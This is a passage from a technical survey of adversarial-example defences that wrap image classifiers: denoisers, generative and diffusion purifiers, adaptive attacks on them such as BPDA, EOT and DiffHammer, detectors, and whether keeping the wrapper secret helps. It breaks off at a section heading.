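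| What the loss compares | Clean images | Budget 4/255 | Budget 16/255 | Budget 16/255, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Pixels | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| Last convolutional layer | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
| Label scores | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| Predicted and true label | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

The loss that uses the true label, which resembles the one Akhtar and colleagues used for their rectifying network, did best when the attacks came from networks used in training. Matching the scores did better on clean images and on attacks from the new network, probably because the scores contain more information about the image than a single label. The paper calls the tests on the classifier itself "white-box", but the attackers did not know about the denoiser.

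For each brightness value, the paper also compares the change the attack made with the change the denoiser removed. The pixel denoiser removed too little. The denoiser trained on scores removed too much on average, and its corrections varied widely. The paper concludes that the score-trained denoiser reduces the attack's perturbation but also adds its own, which pushes the classifier back towards the right answer.

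This correction transferred to other classifiers. The denoiser trained with Inception V3 raised a ResNet's accuracy under attack from 38.4% to 71.7% at a budget of 16/255, close to the 72.9% that a denoiser trained for that ResNet achieved. The correction also worked on classes absent from the denoiser's training data. An ensemble of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition with 156 submitted attacks.

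### Projection by generative models

A denoiser trained on attacked images may fail on attacks unlike those in its training set, as the rectifying network did. A generative model avoids this problem because it learns only what natural images look like. The rectifier replaces the input with a similar image that has high probability under the model, which is loosely a projection onto the set of natural images.

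Defense-GAN (2018) does this with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network, the generator $G$, turns a list of random numbers $u$ into an image, while a second learns to tell generated images from real ones. After training, the defender searches for the numbers whose image is closest to the input $x'$,

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|G(u) - x'\|_2^2,$$

and gives the classifier $G(u^*)$ in place of the input. The classifier sees only images that the generator can make. If the generator cannot reproduce the perturbation, it is gone, but so is any real detail that the generator cannot reproduce.

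PixelDefend, also from 2018, uses an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from those before it. The defence goes through the image pixel by pixel and sets each value to the most probable one under the model within a small range of the original. The output therefore stays close to the input, whereas the nearest image a GAN can make may be far from it.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that such purifiers usually did worse than classifiers trained on attacked images. One common explanation was mode collapse, in which a GAN fails to learn whole kinds of image. If a GAN has never learned to draw a certain breed of dog, its closest match to a photo of that breed may show another breed.

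Naseer, Khan and colleagues, in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), combined a critic like that of a GAN with training on perturbed images. Their purifier restores an existing image instead of generating one from random numbers. To create the training perturbations, they used a frozen network, VGG, and no labels:

1. Add random noise to a clean image.
2. Compare VGG's internal responses to the noisy image and the clean one.
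3. Change the noisy image in the direction that increases the difference, and cut the change back to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

The purifier then learns to undo the damage. Its loss has three parts: the difference between the purified and clean images in VGG's responses, their difference in pixels, and a penalty when the critic can tell them apart. Training did not reach a useful result without the VGG term, which agrees with what Liao's group had found about pixel losses.

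Based on a comparison of two attacks, Naseer and his colleagues expected that perturbations that distort a network's internal responses would resemble those that transfer between networks. As the number of steps increased, one attack distorted the responses less and fooled another network less often, while the second attack maintained both its distortion and its success rate. Two attacks are thin evidence for a general rule, but the purifier did cut the success rate of one strong transfer attack to 31.9%, from 79.8% according to the paper's results section or 82.6% according to its abstract.

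They also left out the direct connection from input to output that Liao's U-shaped network has, because that connection could carry the perturbation past the purifier. The network therefore has to rebuild the whole image, including the parts the attacker did not damage.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove random noise from images. Starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps produces a new image. DiffPure, the method that Nie and colleagues introduced, starts from the incoming image instead:

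1. Choose a noise level $t$.
2. Compute $x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z$, where $x$ is the incoming image, $z$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises.
3. Remove the noise in small steps. Each step moves the image towards more probable images at the current noise level and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Pass the result to the classifier.

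The defender can use an existing diffusion model and needs neither attacked images nor access to the classifier. Nie et al. proved that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, unless they are already the same. But too much noise removes the object the classifier is meant to recognise, so the defender has to choose an intermediate noise level.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 relative to the image, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to $a_t \approx 0.94$. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the noise is about 64 levels, eight times as large as a perturbation of 8/255. It hides the perturbation, but also any texture whose contrast is only 8 levels. Large shapes survive because averaging over 32 by 32 pixels reduces the noise to about 2 levels.

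The noise hides the perturbation, but anyone who knew its pattern could still detect it easily. If all 150,528 values of an image change by 8/255, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 12, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25 in any single direction. Purification therefore depends on the denoising steps to remove the pattern along with the noise instead of rebuilding it.

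Nie and his co-authors also derived a bound on the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean image. If the model's estimated denoising directions are bounded in length, then with high probability

$$\|\hat x - x\|_2 \leq \|\rho\|_2 + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t)}-1}\,C_\delta + \gamma(t)\,C_s,$$

where $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants and $\gamma(t)$ rises with the noise level. The right-hand side is never smaller than the length of the perturbation. The bound therefore limits the damage that purification can do, but it cannot show that purification brings the image closer to the original.

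Diffusion purification usually moves an attacked image farther from the clean one. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255 and then purified them. Purification raised the average Euclidean distance from the clean image from 1.077 to 3.641. It lowered a standard measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images, from 0.965 to 0.796. They found the same increase in distance with other attacks, on ImageNet, and with random noise in place of an attack.

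The purified images were more typical, meaning their distribution was closer to that of clean images. But when Yuezhang and Wei compared several diffusion methods and noise levels, those with more typical output were not consistently more robust. Räber and colleagues tested compression networks, but found that these became steadily more robust as their output became more realistic. The results don't necessarily conflict, because realism may improve robustness within one design without explaining the differences between designs. Räber and colleagues changed one setting within a network, and left out diffusion models because they required too much computation to test at scale.

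Yuezhang and Wei attribute the genuine part of the robustness to compression of the space around each image. They purified many slightly different versions of the same image. The images' average distance from their centre rose from 1.004 to 3.282 when each run used new random noise, but fell to 0.241 when every run used the same noise. The purifier thus moves an image a long way, in a direction that depends mostly on the noise, but when the noise is the same it leaves neighbouring images about a quarter as far apart.

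A clean image and an attacked one can therefore receive the same label after purification, even though both have moved far from where they started. Models that compressed the neighbourhood more were also more robust when the noise was fixed. The compression acts mainly on changes that make an image look unnatural, so a perturbation that turns one plausible image into another largely survives. The rest of the measured robustness came from the randomness, which makes good attack directions harder to find. Later attacks on the whole wrapped system brought DiffPure's robust accuracy well below the original estimate.

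### Smoothing and redirection

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared the responses of filters, JPEG and diffusion purifiers at each point of the image. They added five random patterns of plus or minus 16/255 to an image and purified each version. For purifiers that use randomness, they averaged ten runs. They then compared the results with the purified version of the unperturbed image and sorted each brightness value into one of three groups:

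- Purified, if the output changed by at most 2/255 for every pattern.
- Smooth, if the output always changed by more than that and in the same direction, although the input had moved both up and down.
- Sensitive, in all other cases.

Many points were smooth and fewer were purified. Wang and colleagues concluded that purifiers mostly suppress or redirect perturbations and rarely reverse them. At a smooth point, the output no longer follows the sign the attacker chose, but it does not return to its unperturbed value. At a purified point, the output returns to what the purifier produces from the clean image, which may differ from the clean image. This fits the measurements of Yuezhang and Wei, and Liao's finding that a denoiser can restore the label while increasing the pixel noise.

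The maps record responses to random noise, so they may not show how a purifier responds to a pattern that an attacker has chosen to survive purification. Such a pattern could have the most effect at the sensitive points. Stronger purifiers had fewer sensitive points, but these points overlapped between purifiers of different kinds, which helps an attacker who has to develop the attack on a surrogate.

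Wang's team also compared purified images with clean inputs. Filters and JPEG changed them little, while diffusion purifiers altered their structure noticeably.

### Recent diffusion variants

Much of the later work on diffusion purifiers aims to add more noise without losing the image's content. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes early methods that use the attacked image to guide the denoising. This preserves more of the content, but the guide still contains the perturbation.

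Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add more noise in both directions and correct the image during denoising so that it stays near the input. They call the main danger "purification error", in which the denoising steps return a natural-looking image that belongs to the wrong class. They aim to keep the purified image between a minimum and a maximum distance from the original, because attacked images lie near the boundary between classes and a purified image that barely moves may end up on the wrong side.

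In the NADD paper's own tests on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the method had a robust accuracy of 44.23%, about two points above the best earlier method. That figure is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, but the gain in speed is easier to verify. NADD needs 29 denoising steps and takes 1.08 seconds per image on an H100 graphics processor. DiffPure takes 4.13 seconds, and a 2023 method by Lee and Kim that purifies the image eight times takes 46.98 seconds.

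SSNI, a method from 2025, adjusts the noise level for each image instead of using one level for all. This should help most with clean images, which heavy noise only harms. Another recent method, cited by Yuezhang and Wei, reduces the denoising to a single step. Other researchers use diffusion denoisers to prove robustness guarantees by classifying many noisy copies of an input.

### Benefits and costs

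All these rectifiers leave the classifier unchanged, and one wrapper can often protect several models. Filters and diffusion purifiers do not depend on the classifier. Liao's denoiser worked nearly as well on a second classifier, and Naseer's purifier also protected systems that locate or outline objects. But trained rectifiers do not always transfer between models. The rectifying network trained for GoogLeNet did poorly on CaffeNet.

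Wang and colleagues measured how much several rectifiers reduced accuracy on clean images that an unprotected ResNet-50 labelled correctly. They also attacked the unprotected classifier with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and passed the attacked images through each rectifier.

| Rectifier | Clean images labelled correctly | Attacked images labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
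| Averaging over 5 by 5 pixels | 87.0% | 31.4% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 89.4% | 19.4% |
| DiffPure | 95.2% | 6.0% |
| SSNI | 97.8% | 6.2% |

The diffusion purifiers did better than the simple transformations in both columns, although these attackers knew nothing about the wrapper. SSNI lost less than half as much clean accuracy as DiffPure did and gave almost the same protection. Liao's denoiser lost only half a percentage point of clean accuracy in its own test, but it needs attacked images for training.

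Diffusion purifiers are accurate but slow. A filter takes a negligible fraction of a second and a trained denoiser needs one pass through a network, but DiffPure's running time grows with the noise level. Nie and colleagues considered it too slow for real-time use. They also found that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so the method cannot defend against corruptions that alter an image's colours.

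## Attacks aimed at the wrapper and the classifier together

An adaptive attacker treats the wrapped system, $F(x) = C(R(x))$, as one function. The perturbations that fool $F$ can differ sharply from those that fool $C$, so a wrapper that stops every attack designed against $C$ alone may add little protection against this attacker.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two brightness values, $a$ and $b$, which may be negative to keep the numbers simple. The classifier computes the score $3a + 4b$ and returns the positive class if it is above 0. The clean image is $(0.2, 1)$. The rectifier sets $a$ to 0 and leaves $b$ unchanged. The attacker wants the negative class and can change the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.1.

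An unaware attacker uses the gradient of the bare score, which is $(3, 4)$ and has length 5. The largest allowed step against it is $-1.1 \times (3,4)/5 = (-0.66, -0.88)$. An adaptive attacker uses the gradient of the wrapped score $4b$, which is $(0, 4)$, and so applies the whole step to $b$.

| Attack | Resulting image | Bare score | Wrapped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 1) | 4.6 | 4.0 |
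| Unaware | (−0.46, 0.12) | −0.90 | 0.48 |
| Adaptive | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Each attack fools only the system it was computed on. The unaware attacker used much of the budget on a value that the rectifier discards. The adaptive attacker's image would not fool the unprotected classifier, so a defender who trains a rectifier on images that fool $C$ would never include it.

The rectifier helps a little. Fooling the bare classifier takes a perturbation of length $4.6/5 = 0.92$, while fooling the wrapped system takes one of length 1.0, which is enough to bring $b$ down to 0. But the unaware attack fails until its perturbation reaches length 1.25, so a defender who tests only that attack will overestimate the improvement about fourfold.

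### Gradients through the whole system

By the chain rule, the gradient that the adaptive attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L(C(R(x)), y) = J_R(x)^{\top} g, \qquad g = \nabla_u L(C(u), y)\big|_{u = R(x)} .$$

Here $g$ is the classifier's gradient at the rectified image, and $J_R$ is the matrix of the rectifier's derivatives, which records how each output value responds to each input value. In the example, $J_R$ turns $(3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$. If the rectifier is a neural network, ordinary backpropagation computes the product.

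Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser of Liao and colleagues together with its classifier, using the code and trained weights that Liao's team had released. The denoiser had kept accuracy at 75.2% against attacks that ignored it, with perturbations of up to 4/255. With the same limit, unmodified projected gradient descent through both the denoiser and the classifier reduced accuracy to 0%. Targeted attacks produced the chosen wrong label in 100% of attempts.

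Liao and his co-authors acknowledged that their tests used attackers unaware of the defence, whom Carlini and Wagner call "oblivious". Athalye and Carlini replied that security against such attackers "is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

End-to-end gradients can still fail to guide an attack, even when the software returns them without an error. Räber and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 behind Hyperprior, a neural compression network, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Accuracy was 78.84% under the attack and 78.73% without it. In a longer attack, they replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with random numbers and the result hardly changed, so the true gradient had evidently given the attack no useful direction. When they used a better substitute for the gradient, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

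### Substitute gradients

That last result used backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real rectifier in the forward pass but uses the derivatives of a similar, smoother function in the backward pass. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Its matrix of derivatives does not change $g$, so the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the rectified image and applies it directly to the input.

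Reducing an image's brightness values to three bits shows why the identity substitute can work. Most small changes to a brightness value don't change the output, so the derivative is zero and gives gradient descent no direction. The substitute is wrong at almost every point but roughly right over tens of levels, because over that range lower inputs give lower outputs.

Athalye and Carlini used BPDA against Pixel Deflection, a wrapper that replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image. The replacement step has no useful gradient, but the images before and after it are similar. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy again fell to 0%. They also obtained a label of their choice for 97% of images, counting an attack as successful only if the randomised system returned that label nine times out of ten.

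In the two-pixel example, the identity substitute fails because the rectifier treats the two values differently. The substitute gives the attacker $(3, 4)$, the same direction as the unaware attack, and more steps do not help. The attack ends at $(-0.46, 0.12)$, where the wrapped score is still 0.48. If the rectifier had halved both values, the direction would have been right, and the substitute would have worked as well as the true gradient.

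Diffusion purifiers differ from the identity in the same way. Yuezhang and Wei note that BPDA assumes purification brings attacked images close to clean ones, but their measurements contradict this assumption. Because diffusion mainly suppresses changes that look unnatural, $g$ has the wrong direction as well as the wrong size.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that attacks were weaker when they approximated the purifier's gradients with BPDA than when they computed them directly. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept an accuracy of 81.45% under BPDA but only 46.84% under direct gradients. DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, kept 47.18% under BPDA and 0% under direct gradients. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) made a more controlled comparison. Leaving the purifier's derivatives out of its attack, with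 the rest unchanged, raised DiffPure's average accuracy by 27.44 points.

An attacker can also train the substitute. Räber's team trained a U-shaped network to imitate each compressor and used that network in the backward pass. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent, with a budget of 4/255. JPEG has no useful gradient, so its entry in the third column comes from a smoothed version.

| Compressor | No attack | Gradients through the compressor | Identity | Trained imitation |
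|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30 | 8.72 | 18.70 | 5.19 |
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 11.83 | 44.65 | 24.04 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 35.88 | 56.36 | 47.62 |

The identity works fairly well for JPEG and Hyperprior, which are designed mostly to reproduce the input, but badly for HiFiC and CRDR, which add plausible detail of their own. No single method gives the lowest figure in every row, so a defender who runs only one of them can easily overestimate a wrapper's robustness.

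### Averaging over random draws

Many rectifiers are random. Two runs of DiffPure on the same image add different noise, and a perturbation tuned to one run may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with this by averaging the gradient over several runs:

$$\nabla_x \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(C(R_i(x)), y\big),$$

where each $R_i$ is the rectifier with a fresh random draw. The parts of the gradient that depend on chance tend to cancel, and the part common to all draws remains. With 20 draws, the random part shrinks by a factor of about 4.5.

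Averaging gradients over random draws helps the attacker only if the draws share a weakness. Suppose half of them fail when the attacker brightens a patch and the other half fail when the attacker darkens it. The average gradient is near zero, although either change would fool the system half the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues call this a "gradient dilemma" and argue it is common in diffusion purification.

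Their attack, DiffHammer, looks for the largest group of draws that one perturbation could fool. In each round it does the following.

1. Purify the current image ten times and compute the classifier's gradient at each output.
2. Estimate from these gradients how likely each draw is to belong to the group.
3. Average the gradients, giving more weight to likely members.
4. Send the average back through one representative purification, instead of backpropagating through all ten.
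5. Update the perturbation as in ordinary projected gradient descent.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, dispute the need for this selection. They argue that accurate gradients let an ordinary attack steer the diffusion model itself, so there is no fixed division into vulnerable and resistant draws. They also found errors in DiffHammer's gradient code. When they repeated the attack with exact gradients and chose the label by a vote over ten purifications, selection made no real difference against DiffPure. It weakened the attack against GDMP, a purifier that uses the incoming image to guide the denoising, where accuracy was 25.39% with selection and 16.80% without.

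Kassis and his co-authors' results are less clear when even one wrong label in ten runs counts as a successful attack. By that measure, DiffPure's accuracy was 10.16% with selection and 17.19% without it. They attribute such differences to chance, but this one amounts to 18 of 256 images, so selection may still help an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly.

### Attacks on a detector

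A detector gives the attacker a choice. Under the decision rule of Akhtar and colleagues, an attack $x'$ succeeds in either of two cases:

$$D(x') = 0 \text{ and } C(x') \neq y, \qquad\text{or}\qquad D(x') = 1 \text{ and } C(R(x')) \neq y.$$

Adding a detector to the two-pixel example defeats both attacks from the first table. The detector measures how much the rectifier changes the image and fires when $a$ is above 0.3 or below −0.3. The unaware attack triggers the detector, and the rectifier restores the label. The adaptive attack does not trigger it, so the bare classifier labels the image correctly.

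But the attacker can still succeed with or without triggering the detector. The image $(-0.2, 0)$ passes the detector because the rectifier changes it exactly as much as it changes the clean image, and its bare score is −0.6. The image $(0.4, -0.05)$ triggers the detector, but its score after rectification is −0.2. Both perturbations have length about 1.1, which is within the budget.

On a real system, the attacker adds the detector to the loss. If $d(x')$ is the detector's score, positive when it fires, the attacker who wants to pass unnoticed maximises

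$$L(C(x'), y) - \lambda \max(0, d(x')),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for detection. The attacker who is content to be detected replaces $C(x')$ with $C(R(x'))$ and penalises negative scores instead. Every step of Akhtar's detector has a usable gradient at almost every point, so neither attack would need a substitute. A system that rejects suspicious inputs instead of rectifying them closes off the second route, at the price of turning away some clean images.

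The best-known evidence on detectors is Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which bypassed ten detection methods. Athalye and Carlini explain that the study included an attacker unaware of the defence only as an extremely weak case, to show that some defences fail even then. The study also found that schemes which failed against an attacker with full knowledge tended to fail against one who knew about the defence but not its exact parameters. This is unsurprising if a detector behaves like one more binary classifier, as Wang and colleagues put it in their study of vulnerabilities shared between purifiers, because adversarial perturbations work against classifiers in general, whether they have two labels or 1,000.

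### Diffusion purification under attack

Diffusion purifiers are harder to attack than Liao's denoiser because they run for many steps. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three obstacles. DiffPure applies a deep network hundreds of times, so the gradient passes through thousands of layers and can shrink towards zero or grow out of control. Storing every intermediate result for backpropagation takes more memory than a GPU has. The random noise also makes each gradient unreliable.

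Nie and colleagues knew that DiffPure needed an adaptive test, and they addressed the memory problem with the adjoint method. This method treats purification as a differential equation and computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time, without storing intermediate results. In their tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, DiffPure beat the best classifiers trained on attacked images by up to 5.44 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points on ImageNet.

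The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the equation solver. Lee and Kim avoided the solver by building a shortened purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. This version fits in memory, so they could backpropagate through it directly. They also used projected gradient descent, averaged over 20 draws, because AutoAttack did worse against a random defence. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.38% with adjoint gradients to 46.84%. GDMP's fell from 75.59% under BPDA, the attack that had supported its original claim, to 24.06%.

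Kang's team kept the full purifier and reduced memory use instead. Their attack, DiffAttack, saves only the intermediate images on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it recomputes each step, takes the gradient through it and frees the memory before moving to the next. To prevent the gradient from vanishing, it adds a second loss that pushes the partly denoised images away from the noisy images at the same stage of the forward diffusion process. They reported that robust accuracy was more than 20 points lower than under earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and more than 10 points lower on ImageNet at 4/255. In later tests by Wang, Fu and colleagues, however, DiffAttack was weaker than plain projected gradient descent, leaving DiffPure with 57.60% accuracy compared with 52.73%.

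Those tests also measured the attacks' success differently. Earlier studies purified the final attacked image once and recorded the label. But an attacker trying to get past a login check can submit the same image repeatedly, and each submission gets fresh noise. A perturbation that works on 20% of draws has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. Wang, Fu and colleagues therefore purified each image ten times and reported both the average accuracy and the worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if all ten labels are. Under the DiffHammer attack, DiffPure's average accuracy was 42.54% and its worst-case accuracy was 22.66%. The attack's effect is slightly smaller than the worst-case figure suggests, because worst-case accuracy was only 76.56% on clean images.

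Kassis and his co-authors then found errors in every earlier implementation of exact backpropagation that they examined. Some probably recomputed the purification steps at slightly different times from those of the forward pass, because a software library had rounded the numbers. When they corrected these errors and ran AutoAttack for 100 rounds, DiffPure's worst-case accuracy was 17.19%. A majority vote over ten purifications raised it to 39.45%, because an attack then has to succeed on most of the purified copies rather than just one.

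The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The classifiers and test images differ between studies, so small differences mean little.

| Attack | Tested by | Budget | Single purification | Worst of ten | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA, identity | Lee and Kim | 8/255 | 81.45 | – | – |
| Adjoint gradients | Lee and Kim | 8/255 | 74.38 | – | – |
| Gradients of a shortened purifier | Lee and Kim | 8/255 | 46.84 | – | – |
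| DiffAttack | Wang, Fu and colleagues | 8/255 | 57.60 | 33.79 | – |
| DiffHammer | Wang, Fu and colleagues | 8/255 | 42.54 | 22.66 | – |
| AutoAttack, exact gradients | Kassis and colleagues | 8/255 | – | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| DiffHammer, exact gradients | Kassis and colleagues | 8/255 | – | 10.16 | 38.28 |
| Low-frequency attack | Kassis and colleagues | perceptual limit | – | – | 3.13 |

The purifier is the same throughout. Better gradients alone caused the fall from 74.38% to 46.84%, but part of the later decline comes from the stricter way of counting.

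Incorrect gradients had an even larger effect on MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate it again, but standard software omits these second derivatives unless the user requests them. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67% in the original tests. When Kassis's team included the missing derivatives, it was 25.78% by majority vote and 2.73% in the worst of 128 draws.

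An ordinary perturbation varies from pixel to pixel, and the purifier's noise hides much of it. The low-frequency attack in the last row instead spreads each change over neighbouring pixels. Kassis and colleagues do this by passing the perturbed image through a chain of smoothing filters, whose weights the attack learns separately for every pixel. Instead of limiting a norm, they cap LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares a network's responses to the original and attacked images, at 0.05. Even with majority voting, neither DiffPure nor GDMP kept accuracy above 3.13% on CIFAR-10 or 0.39% on ImageNet.

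These figures are not directly comparable with those at 8/255, because the attack may change individual pixels by more than 8/255. The weakness is also not unique to purifiers. With DiffPure in front of a classifier trained on attacked images, accuracy was 0.78%. But a real attacker cares about whether people notice the change, not about the maximum norm, so the result still counts against diffusion purification as a practical defence.

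*TARO* (2026) repeated the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 against two standard diffusion purifiers, and accuracy fell to 0.0% with both. The paper's own purifier kept substantially more accuracy, including against adversarial images computed on one of the standard purifiers. This result calls for caution, because a new defence can survive the attack that broke its predecessor and still fall to one designed for it. Räber and colleagues raise this objection to Lee and Kim, who tested their improved purifier only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure. In a small test at 8/255, Räber's team reduced that purifier's accuracy to about 20%.

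### Real robustness and the cost of an attack

An image can keep its label under attack because no perturbation within the budget would change it, or because the attack stopped before finding one that would. Only the first case is robustness, since the second protects a system only from attackers who lack the resources to continue.

Attacking a diffusion purifier takes a lot of compute. Lee and Kim's attack took 200 rounds with 20 draws each, or 4,000 purifications per image. DiffPure needs 4.13 seconds to purify one ImageNet picture on an H100, so the forward passes alone would take more than four and a half hours with the full purifier. But the compute required has fallen quickly. DiffAttack cut memory use more than tenfold, and DiffHammer runs about ten times faster when it backpropagates through one draw instead of ten, losing only a few points in effectiveness. An attacker may also need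 only one image that works, while the defender has to purify every image that arrives.

Using many denoising steps seems to add computation but little robustness. In *ADBM* (2024), DiffPure with deterministic denoising had a robust accuracy of 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with one step. Accuracy on clean images was also nearly the same. The single-step version is far easier to attack, so the other 99 steps could mainly have made DiffPure look robust in a weak test.

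Compression networks can be tested more thoroughly because they are fast. CRDR, the network with adjustable realism that Räber's team studied, processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's purifier takes over an hour on the same graphics card. The 34.5% accuracy at high realism came from attacks of only ten steps. The researchers also ran much longer attacks on a subset of 5,000 ImageNet images, with the same budget of 4/255.

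| Attack steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

Nearly half of the accuracy that the realistic version kept after ten steps therefore survived only because the attack was too short. The decline then levels off. Doubling the steps from 200 to 400 lowers accuracy by less than one point, so running the same attack for longer is unlikely to remove what remains. The realistic version also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% compared with 17%, so its advantage doesn't come only from harming images less.

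This is some of the best evidence that a wrapper can provide real robustness, though only a small amount. An attacker with 400 steps defeats the system on more than two-thirds of the images that it would otherwise label correctly, and accuracy is only 6.46% with a budget of 8/255. A different attack could do better. Räber and his co-authors call for attacks that alter meaningful features of the image instead of adding pixel noise.

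Randomness is harder to classify. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who knew the purifier's random draws in advance. It concluded that diffusion purifiers mainly evade effective attack directions by chance and do little to remove perturbations. Yuezhang and Wei are less harsh and credit part of the robustness to compression. If the attacker cannot predict the draw, randomness does protect against a single submission, but much less against ten, as the worst-case figures show. Majority voting restores some of the protection, but each extra purification adds computation for the defender.

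Purifiers also lower the accuracy of classifiers that are already robust. Wang, Fu and colleagues put DiffPure in front of a classifier trained on attacked images, whose robust accuracy on its own was 60.0% at 8/255. With the purifier, average accuracy under the strongest attack was 51.75%, and worst-of-ten accuracy was about 35%. Räber's team added CRDR to 11 of the most robust classifiers on a public leaderboard, and accuracy fell for every one.

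## The argument for keeping the wrapper secret

An adaptive attacker needs the rectifier itself, or a substitute close enough to supply useful gradients. Akhtar and colleagues proposed keeping both the rectifier and the detector out of the attacker's reach. They gave the idea only a few sentences, but their reasoning seems to be this:

1. The wrapper is separate from the classifier, so an operator can hide it even if the classifier is public.
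2. An attacker who cannot see the wrapper cannot optimise a perturbation through it.
3. That leaves attacks on the classifier alone, which the wrapper rectifies.
4. A hidden wrapper therefore protects the classifier.

The authors concede in a footnote that an attacker who learns the secret could backpropagate through the rectifier and the classifier together and mount stronger attacks. They add that "stronger perturbations are also more easily detectable by our detector". Their experiments did not include a joint attack, so they tested neither how strong it would be nor whether the detector would catch it.

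### What an operator can hide

A wrapper is easier to hide than most parts of a system. The rectifying network is small and can stay on the operator's server, so that users see only the labels it returns. Even if the operator uses a classifier that anyone can download, as in the web shop that Lin and colleagues simulated, they can still keep the wrapper private.

Keeping the wrapper secret is harder when the system doesn't run on a server. Akhtar and his co-authors mention altered road signs as a reason to defend classifiers, but an attacker can get a car's wrapper by buying the car. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) builds a defence around a secret and assumes that it will run on protected servers or special chips.

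The operator may be hiding any of several things:

- **The design.** The attacker does not know what the wrapper does, or even that there is one.
- **The trained weights.** The attacker knows the architecture and the training procedure, but not the numbers that training produced.
- **A key.** The whole design is public except for a random value that selects one version of it.
- **Fresh randomness.** The wrapper draws new random numbers for every input, so nobody can know them in advance.

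Akhtar's team published the rectifying network's layers, its loss and the method for producing its training data, so the design is no longer secret. Operators who adopt it can hide only the weights and the fact that they are using it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design, and that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces how this became the standard view in computer security. The principle allows secrets but puts them in a key, which the defender can change much more easily than a design.

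Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker can do no more than send queries. A defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but should justify doing so, and the secret should generally meet two conditions:

- It is easy to replace, meaning that an efficient procedure can generate a new secret if the old one leaks.
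- It is impossible to extract, meaning that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to the classifier's output. Suppose a public classifier gives an image the scores (2.0, 1.0) and the protected system returns (2.3, 0.5). Subtracting the public scores from the protected ones gives the vector (0.3, −0.5), so an attacker can recover the secret with a single query.

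Fresh randomness meets both conditions because each draw is used only once. It is therefore an acceptable secret, but not necessarily a strong defence. The attacks on DiffPure succeeded by averaging over many draws, without knowing any of them in advance.

### The rectifier's weights as a secret

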